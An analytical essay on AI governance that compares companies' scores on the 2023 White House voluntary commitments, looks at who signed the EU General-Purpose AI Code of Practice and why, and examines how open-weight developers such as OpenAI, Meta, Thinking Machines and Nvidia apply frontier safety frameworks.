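In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage in the text. They scored all 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores. They used only evidence the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they judged the company's flagship.

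Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. Chance could account for much of that agreement, because two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about 50% of the time. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's total, so small differences between companies mean little.

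Adding up the individual scores gives an average for each round.

| Round | Points out of 30 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 25, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, Amazon 20, Meta 20, Inflection 11 | 145 of 210 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 16, Nvidia 15, Salesforce 15, Palantir 14, Cohere 13, Scale AI 12, Adobe 11, Stability AI 11 | 107 of 240 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 4 | 4 of 30 | 13.3% |
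| All | | 256 of 480 | 53.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly lower averages, 52% overall and 42.5% for the September round, because a few of its scores differ from those in the paper's tables. The main difference is in the scores for protecting model weights. In the text, the average is 17% and 11 companies, including Palantir, have no points. In the tables, Palantir gets all three points by default because it does not seem to develop frontier models. This raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies with no points.

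The gap between the two large rounds varies a good deal from one commitment to another.

| Commitment | Indicators | July 2023 round | September 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 75% | 38% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 38% | 13%, all from Palantir's default points |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 100% | 97% |
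| Public reporting | 7 | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 71% | 41% |
| Addressing society's challenges | 3 | 43% | 33% |

Some indicators do little to distinguish the companies. All 16 earned the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because all had joined the same government-run consortium, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### What could explain the gap between rounds

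Time explains little of the gap between the July and September companies, since the September companies had at least 15 months to act before the cut-off, only about two months less than the July companies. Apple had only five months, so its 13% score can't be fairly compared with the others.

The scoring rules favoured the September companies on one commitment, marking AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues gave full marks to any company whose flagship model produces no audio or images, which helped six of the eight September companies but only two of the seven July ones. Excluding this commitment lowers the July average to 64% (117 of 182) and the September average to 37% (76 of 208), and widens the gap from 24 points to 28.

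One scoring rule was harsh on the September companies. To earn the point for covering all the listed dangers in red-teaming, a company had to promise to test for every one, as in the July text, but the September companies had promised to do so only where relevant. Even if all eight had received that point, their average would have risen only to 48%.

The gap follows membership of the Frontier Model Forum more closely than the date of signing. The Forum is an industry association that works on the safety of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies have the six highest scores, with an average of 74%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, which is below the September average. This is only one company, but its score suggests that signing early did not in itself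 make much difference.

Forum membership directly earned companies one point on each of two indicators, sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that circulates sensitive information about risks. Leaving out both indicators reduces the gap only from 24 points to 22. The members' other advantages probably matter more. Most can afford large safety teams, and all of them build general-purpose models, the kind the White House had in mind. Money alone is not enough, since Nvidia and Apple, two of the richest companies in the world, scored 50% and 13%.

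Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Scale AI tests other developers' models commercially and had red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI, but it received no red-teaming points because the researchers scored its own product, a military planning tool called Donovan. Companies that do little model training also had few weights to protect. The commitments sometimes fit July signatories poorly too. The researchers judged Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model that the July text would probably not have covered, and withheld a point because its safety evaluations did not include chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

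These comparisons don't show whether signing changed what a company did, because Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had declined to sign, or score the signatories before they signed. Their search went back to the beginning of 2023, so a company could earn points for something it did months before signing. A comparison like those made for Responsible Care would score both the signatories and developers that never signed, such as Mistral or AI21 Labs, on the 30 indicators at the start and end of the period.

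### Disclosure and conduct

A company earned a point only if the researchers found public evidence that it had kept that part of its promise. If they never awarded a point undeservedly, then

score = share of promises kept × share of kept promises with public evidence.

Differences in publishing could in principle explain the whole gap between the July and September companies. If both groups kept 80% of their promises, but the July companies published evidence for 86% of what they did and the September companies for 56%, their average scores would be 69% and 45%, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues found.

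Some companies may have done work that their scores don't reflect. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it did not make clear which risks they covered. Apple described both manual and automated red-teaming and got no point for the same reason. A company's silence about how it protects model weights is harder to interpret, since a company with good security may not want to describe it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

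Two of the commitments, however, have to be carried out publicly. One is to publish reports on models, and the other is to reward people for finding flaws, which attracts few reports if hardly anyone knows about the reward. On the nine indicators for these commitments, the July companies averaged 75% (47 of 63) and the September companies 49% (35 of 72), a gap about as large as the overall one. Nondisclosure is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the September companies probably did less of what they had promised, at least on these two commitments.

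Points can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewarding reports of flaws, citing an announcement the company made in 2023. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, quotes the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, who said that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models. He thought that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly, because the loose wording allowed it.

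The same article cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI still received full marks for red-teaming, based largely on its documentation for a later model, o1. Both accounts can be true. By excluding press reports, the researchers treated every company alike and let each control its own score, but they also lost the kind of source most likely to reveal decoupling.

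The scores did not always reflect conduct that the researchers knew about. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues observe that its end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, since the White House had never said what would be enough.

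A high score is better evidence that a company documents its safety work than that the work is good. A low score may mean that the company did little, published little, or signed commitments that did not fit its business.

### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations to governments that seek voluntary commitments. Each commitment should state a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Governments should tailor commitments to each company, or to its role in the supply chain, instead of giving a chipmaker and a chatbot developer the same list. Companies should also have to show the public what they did, for example in a report six months after signing, which would help outsiders judge whether signing had changed anything.

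The White House followed some of this advice in its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic has a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend this practice to other companies, though they do not endorse every claim on the page. They disagreed with some companies' self-assessments. Meta, for instance, counted its public documentation as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing information that was not already public.

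Regular reports would make it easier to find promises that companies had kept, but would do less to expose broken ones, because companies can leave out their failures. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

### Later scores for the same companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) produced a very different ranking. It scored 13 developers, including six that had signed the White House commitments, on 100 indicators of openness about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. IBM, which signed in September and scored 53% in the earlier study, scored 95 out of 100, the highest in the index's history. The other five signatories, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all belong to the Frontier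 Model Forum and came in the middle group, which averaged 36.

The two studies share two authors and a similar method, so the reversal probably comes from differences in the questions and the companies' effort. IBM supplied its own report to the index, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's information themselves. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may want detailed documentation before they buy, which would give these companies a commercial reason to provide it regardless of any White House commitment.

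The index includes seven developers that never signed. Writer and AI21 Labs came near the top, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the middle, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI at the bottom. No signatory was in the bottom group, but signing was otherwise a poor predictor of openness. All five Forum members scored lower than in 2024, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 29 points (Meta). Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators since then, so harder questions may account for part of the decline.

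Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored companies on what they promise rather than what they disclose. They applied 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the safety policies that 12 developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. They had scored 80% and 43% on the White House commitments. The two sets of scores are not comparable, because a company can document that it kept a modest promise and still have promised much less than a nuclear operator would. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company's written commitments may not reflect its practice.

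## The EU code's safety chapter: signatories with no systemic-risk model

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice helps companies comply with a statute, the EU AI Act, whereas a company that ignored its White House commitments broke no law. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). But the European Commission also lets developers sign a chapter of the code on duties they do not have.

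### Three chapters and who may sign them

A *general-purpose AI model*, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks. Independent experts drafted a code for companies that provide these models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency chapter covers the documents a provider prepares for regulators and for businesses that build on its model. The copyright chapter deals mainly with how providers collect training data. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), these two chapters are for all providers because they correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55, which covers only systemic-risk models.

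The Act applies the systemic-risk label only to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which costs millions of dollars in computing power.

Signing the code is voluntary. The code creates no new legal duties, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

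Companies can sign some chapters of the code and not others, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers told they can opt out*, but they cannot use chapters they have not signed to demonstrate compliance. Developers that are not building a systemic-risk model and do not intend to may still sign the safety chapter, but the European Commission expects them to specify which of their models it will cover. Any signatory may withdraw at any time.

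Signing the chapter commits a small developer to almost nothing unless it names a model that the commitments will cover. The chapter's glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so a promise to assess "the model" before release doesn't apply to anything a smaller developer makes.

### How the Act treats open-source models

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers of models under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the transparency documents unless the model has systemic risk. They still have to respect copyright, so the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) applied its copyright section to every general-purpose model. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets people use, modify and share the model. A small developer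 whose models are all open source therefore has few duties under Article 53, and the code saves it less trouble than it saves a developer of closed models.

The whole safety chapter applies to an open-weight model with systemic risk, except that the commitments on preventing theft end once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them. Other commitments become harder to keep. Safeguards must withstand *fine-tuning attacks*, in which someone retrains a downloaded model to remove them. The chapter also lists recalling a model as a response to unacceptable risk, but a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. One of the chapter's suggested safeguards is to withhold the weights at first.

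### What the safety chapter requires

The chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory starts by writing a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. For each risk, the framework normally defines measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards needed at each level. The signatory also estimates when its models will reach the next level. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model, and must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

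The company then assesses the model itself. Four risks are always on its list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

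The company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold the model back. The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk, much as chemical firms in Responsible Care chose their own environmental goals. Unlike in that program, a regulator sees the reasoning: by the release date, the company should normally give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

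Serious incidents also have reporting deadlines. The company has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

A company that signs the safety chapter also has to decide who inside it is responsible for the safety work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The Commission published this guidance in October 2026, more than a year after the code, and focused on the division of jobs because it most needed clarification. In a company of 20 people, the same few managers might have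 to do all four.

### What this would cost a small firm

The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo on the European Parliament's draft of the Act, assumed that making one model compliant would take five employees three months of full-time work, or 15 person-months. On that early, rough estimate, each model would take about 4% of a year's staff time at a developer with 30 employees and about 0.04% at a company with 3,000.

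The memo covered cutting-edge models and predates the code, so the figure for a small developer could be much higher or lower. A weaker model needs less testing, but a firm that has never tested for biological weapons risks has to hire people who know how or pay someone else to do it.

The chapter makes some allowances for small and medium-sized companies. They can put less detail in their reports and make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help arranging access for outside evaluators.

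Two other provisions could spare a small developer more work. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are now good enough that most small developers' models probably qualify. A developer can also compare its new model with a "safe reference model", such as one of its own that was on the market before the code. If the new model scores at most slightly higher on the relevant tests and creates no new danger, the developer does not have to provide free access for outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report.

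Even companies without a safe reference model have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A small signatory could therefore keep every promise in the chapter without the public seeing any of it. If it has published no safety framework, customers and researchers cannot tell whether it has given one to the AI Office.

### The names on the list

The European Commission listed 26 signatories in early August 2025, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. By mid-April 2026 the list had grown to 28 names, with Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, among them. By 1 August it was down to 21, as eight names had gone and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed the same 21 names in September.

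The Commission does not say which signatories have a systemic-risk model, so the table is a judgement based on what the companies make and how much computing power they probably used.

| Systemic-risk model? | Signatories in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Probably | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Unclear | Cohere, Domyn, IBM |
| Apparently not | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, Writer |

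More than half of the signatories appear to have no model that the safety chapter was written for. They include Fastweb, an Italian telecommunications company; ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work; and Pleias, which trains small language models on openly licensed text.

It is less certain how many of the 12 signed the safety chapter. The list mentions xAI separately because xAI signed only one chapter, which suggests that the others signed all three, but it does not record which chapters each firm signed. It also does not show which models a small signatory has put under the safety chapter, although the Commission expects firms to specify them.

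The eight names no longer on the list are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Virtuo Turing and re-inventa, which seems to have been listed originally as Re-AuditIA. None is a well-known developer of general-purpose models. The European Commission's list includes no reason for their absence. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them after finding that they neither provided a general-purpose model nor planned to.

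The firms' names disappeared from the public list of signatories in the months before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The firms may have been willing to be listed only until enforcement began, or the Commission may have removed them after listing them for most of a year without establishing that they belonged there. Either way, being listed doesn't look like good evidence of careful conduct.

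### What a small signatory gains

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission offered signatories simpler compliance, more predictable enforcement and less paperwork. The Commission also said that signatories would enjoy more trust, and that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information and access to their models.

These benefits are real for a small developer that signs the first two chapters, because Article 53 applies to it, but signing the safety chapter adds little. If Article 55 does not apply to a company, the company does not need an easier way to prove compliance with it, and the AI Office has little reason to ask about that compliance.

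Even signatories that do have systemic-risk duties can still face questions from the Commission. It had promised signatories fewer routine questions, but had not exempted them from questions after an incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also explained in July how its safety practices match the code.

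The remaining benefits are access to the regulator and the public listing, which names a firm such as Pleias alongside Google and OpenAI. Signatories can join a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and most have, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Members can comment on draft guidance and hear early what the regulator expects. The taskforce discussed the safety chapter at its fourth meeting in July 2026 (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*). But a company could probably have had both benefits by signing only the transparency and copyright chapters.

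Perhaps the best explanation for why these firms signed the third chapter is that they wanted the first two and the third came with them. The Commission describes leaving out a chapter as an "opt-out". A firm that named no models lost nothing by signing the safety chapter, and refusing it would have been awkward to explain.

### The reasons that Domyn and Aleph Alpha gave

Domyn (2025), an Italian company that sells AI to banks, governments and manufacturers, was one of two smaller European signatories that published their reasons. Six days after the code came out, it announced that it intended to sign. It had helped draft the code and supported the call for simpler rules for small companies, including shorter reports and a single overseer. It also said that trust and legal compliance are essential in its customers' industries.

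The German developer Aleph Alpha had also helped draft the code. In *A Signature and a Stance*, it praised the code for scaling obligations to a provider's size and creating legal certainty, and called transparency "a cornerstone of how we build trust with customers and partners".

Neither company named a model it would put under the safety chapter or pointed to a published safety framework. Aleph Alpha mentioned its model cards and documentation, but those are closer to what the transparency chapter requires.

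With the AI Act already law, both firms seem to have wanted to influence how it would apply to companies their size, and they partly succeeded. A developer that hopes to build a systemic-risk model might plausibly sign to prepare for Article 55, but this is a poor explanation for firms with no such plans, and the Commission's special rule is meant for those firms.

Appealing to customers is a more convincing reason to sign. A bank that buys AI from a small supplier may be reassured to see the supplier on the Commission's list. But the signature does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because a careless developer could sign the safety chapter, name no models and appear on the same list. A buyer could ask which models the supplier named and whether the AI Office has received a report on them, questions that a firm that had done the work could easily answer.

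No public data show whether the small signatories behave more safely than similar firms that did not sign. The AI Office is best placed to compare them, since it should know which models the signatories named.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety chapter but refused the transparency and copyright chapters, which apply to everyone. In a statement quoted by Reuters, it called other parts of the Act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. Since xAI builds some of the largest models, its signature was probably a recognised way to meet duties it already had under Article 55, rather than an opt-in. It must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means.

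Signing the safety chapter added little work for xAI, which would have had to assess severe risks anyway. But a small developer that named a model would be taking on the entire assessment voluntarily.

Meta did not sign any part of the code. In a July 2025 statement that Mondaq reproduced, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules. The Act still binds Meta, so its refusal changed only how it must demonstrate compliance.

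Kaplan's complaint has some merit, though it is hard to reconcile with the code's status as optional guidance. The Commission expects non-signatories to show how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, for example by comparing them with the code's. This gives the code some influence even over companies that reject it. A small developer without a systemic-risk model faces no such pressure over the safety chapter, so its signature is more voluntary than xAI's, but also easier to give without much commitment.

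### The AI Pact and the content-marking code

The Commission had tried a looser scheme before the general-purpose code. In September 2024 it announced that more than 100 companies had signed the pledges of the AI Pact, which invited firms to start following the AI Act before its deadlines. The core pledges were to adopt a strategy for governing AI and complying with the Act, to identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and to teach staff about AI. Companies could add further pledges, such as ensuring human oversight. The Act had entered into force the month before, but most of its duties would apply only later. Joining the Pact therefore fits a wish to prepare for a law better than a wish to prevent one, though the pledges were undemanding enough to suit firms that mainly wanted recognition.

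A second code, on marking AI-generated content, has drawn many more signatories than the general-purpose one. It supports a legal duty that took effect on 2 August 2026. Its first section is for companies that provide generative AI systems and must mark their output so that others can detect it. The second is for organisations that use such systems and must label certain content. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small and recent companies. By 18 November there were 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the first section and 219 the second, including 56 that had signed both.

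Most of the growth in such a list of signatories is not evidence that firms are opting into rules that do not apply to them. A newspaper or advertising agency that publishes AI-generated images may have a legal duty to label them, and the code offers a recognised way to do so. The second section's signatories include the luxury brand Bulgari, the airline Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania, none of which is an AI company.

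The clearest opt-ins are in the first section. The Commission lets firms sign it without being under the duty if they sell tools for marking or detecting AI-generated content, or develop models for other companies to build into their systems. A firm that must mark its output will prefer a model or marking tool that already does what the code requires, so signing helps the supplier sell its product. The customer can also test whether the mark is there, while it is much harder to check that a supplier has kept a promise to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

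Eleven of the 21 signatories of the general-purpose code have also signed the content-marking code, including Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI. Meta, which had rejected the general-purpose code outright, signed the first section of the content-marking code, while xAI is not listed as a signatory.

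## Open-weight AI developers and frontier safety frameworks

The EU's safety duties apply to open-weight models with systemic risk, but American rules restrict open-weight developers much less. California's law covers only developers that use very large amounts of computing power, and the White House left open-weight models out of its 2026 testing plan. Some open-weight developers have still published a frontier safety framework like those the EU code requires, or tested a model as though such a framework bound them.

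### Where the American rules stop

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These developers must publish basic information about each new model above that threshold and report serious safety incidents. Most other duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not distinguish between open and closed models.

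Developers above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the framework must describe how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or evading human control, and what precautions it will take. Fines reach $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, although what would count as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks.

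A common rule of thumb shows how high the computing threshold is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. If Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens and used every parameter for each token, the total would be 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Later rounds of training also count towards the threshold, but a large open-weight model from one of the world's richest companies could still fall outside SB 53.

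White House officials presented a testing plan to leading AI companies on 4 August, following an executive order of 2 June 2026. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan who said it would not apply to open-weight models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a developer can voluntarily give the government a closed model for up to 30 days before release. The model must be state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either term.

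Because the plan is voluntary, the exemption relieves open-weight developers of no duty and may deny them a review that their closed-model rivals can get. They also can't easily follow the plan on their own, because the White House had not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What a developer can no longer do after release

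Companies designed most safety frameworks for models they run on their own computers. Stelling and colleagues divide the safeguards in a framework into three kinds. Containment measures protect the model's weights from theft. Deployment measures include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. When these measures are not enough, assurance processes produce positive evidence that the model is safe.

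Containing a model is pointless once its weights are public. Anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and monitoring. The model's refusals are part of the model, but users can remove them by fine-tuning it.

Frameworks often promise to repeat tests after release, because new tools and techniques can make an existing model more capable, but retesting achieves less for open models than for closed ones. If a closed model proves dangerous, its developer can restrict access the same day, whereas the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies. The decision to release an open model therefore has to allow for what people may learn to do with it years later, and nearly all of the framework's value depends on that decision.

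Some developers argue that openness is itself a safeguard. Reflection, an American start-up that unveiled its first open model, Beam, in October 2026, says open systems are safer because more researchers can find vulnerabilities and improve the safeguards (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). Outside researchers do find problems that a developer has missed. But the developer can fix a flaw only in its next version, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw can keep the old one, so openness probably improves the safety of future models more than that of the one already released.

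### Testing the most dangerous version of a model

If users can train the safeguards away, developers learn little about the risk from testing only the model they intend to release. OpenAI accounted for this when it tested gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, before releasing them in August 2025. No American law required the tests, which OpenAI ran under its own Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's researchers tried to do what a capable attacker would do with gpt-oss. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web, and separately on hacking exercises. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both biology and cybersecurity. It may have slightly exceeded other open-weight models in biology.

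Three months later, OpenAI released versions of gpt-oss that classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* states that the earlier worst-case results also apply to these versions, because OpenAI had added no biological or cybersecurity data. The company also tested the new models in conversation, a use it did not intend, because it could not prevent it. This approach sensibly adapts a framework to open weights, but OpenAI measured what its own researchers could achieve with the methods of 2025, and people with the weights can try better methods later.

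Meta has also applied its framework to an open-weight model that writes and reasons about code, as described in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Before release, Meta tested the model in the areas its framework identifies as potentially catastrophic and looked for misaligned behaviour. It released the weights after concluding that the model added no severe risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem.

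Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, went further than Meta in one respect. Four independent organisations tested its Inkling models before it released the weights. The company also ran its own evaluations and a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It considered whether Inkling's accessibility might make an existing harmful capability easier to use, which is useful because an attacker may prefer a convenient model to a slightly stronger one.

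All three companies judged a new model at least partly by comparing it with what was already available. There is a good argument for this, since withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one. But the comparison allows the accepted level of danger to rise a little with each release. Suppose developers treat a 5% increase over the most dangerous open model as immaterial. After 15 such releases, the danger would have doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1), although no developer took a step it considered significant. Stelling and colleagues make a similar criticism of frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. A fixed limit avoids this problem, but a careful company would then sometimes withhold a model while a competitor released an equally dangerous one.

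### Nvidia and the Joint Commitment

Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, but it also develops the open-weight Nemotron models. Stelling and colleagues scored its published policy, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, at 16%. It scored highest on governance (23%) and lowest on risk analysis and evaluation (11%). The policy says Nvidia may test for "emerging risks", but, like the other companies' frameworks, it doesn't describe a process for discovering kinds of danger nobody has listed yet.

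In September 2026 Nvidia also signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to act on the results, outside assessments, and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

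The agreement had no dates until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report from December 2026, gives the timetable that the companies accepted:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce the controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for the controls and will aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee on compliance.

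SpaceX appears in the December list in place of xAI, which it now owns. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. Nvidia could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The companies will also choose the auditors, so in the ranking Prakash reported, this check falls below an audit that someone else pays for.

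The Joint Commitment covers companies rather than particular models, so it includes Nvidia even though the testing plan exempts Nvidia's open models. But some of the controls, which are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, suit closed models better. Nvidia can watch for this when Nemotron runs on its own machines, but not when someone else runs a copy. For open models, an auditor could most usefully check what Nvidia tested before release and who had the power to stop the release.

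### Whether exempt developers asked for government testing

An exempt developer that wanted to prove its model was safe could ask the government to test it. None appears to have done so publicly. Nolan reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model or what doing so would mean.

Open-weight developers had a commercial interest in whether the review covered them. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The review would then be a club good, like the reputation that a voluntary programme gives its members, and open-weight developers would be shut out however careful they were. Others saw the exemption as an advantage because companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles.

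Requesting a review would also have had drawbacks. The review can last 30 days, and Axios reported that the company's employees would have limited access to the model meanwhile. A start-up hurrying to release its first model might not want to wait, particularly when it doesn't know what the government considers a pass. The lack of public requests is therefore weak evidence that these developers did not want scrutiny. Thinking Machines had already obtained outside tests of Inkling before officials presented the plan. Reflection has agreements to supply models to the US Departments of Energy and War, which could ask for tests as customers.

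### A cheaper framework for developers behind the leaders

A small developer might reasonably say that it cannot afford what OpenAI does. The non-profit METR has written a template for this situation, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. It asks for little work while a developer's models are well behind the most capable ones. The developer treats a model as safe, as far as catastrophic risk is concerned, if three conditions hold:

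- The model scores below set levels on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below set levels on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

The template leaves the limits blank but gives earlier scores as a guide. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4%. A developer would choose a limit well below both. It would publish its scores with each release, forecast when its models will cross the limits, and consult an outside auditor every three to six months.

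If a model fails any condition, the developer must follow rules that are much more expensive to comply with. It must test the model for hazardous capabilities as "a malicious actor with access to the full model weights" might, including through harmful fine-tuning. It must then add safeguards that match what it finds, or stop. An outside organisation also audits its compliance every year.

These later rules would often prevent an open release. One requires enough security to stop most criminal groups from stealing a model that could help make chemical or biological weapons, which rules out publishing its weights. The template is therefore most useful to open-weight developers for deciding when they must stop publishing weights.

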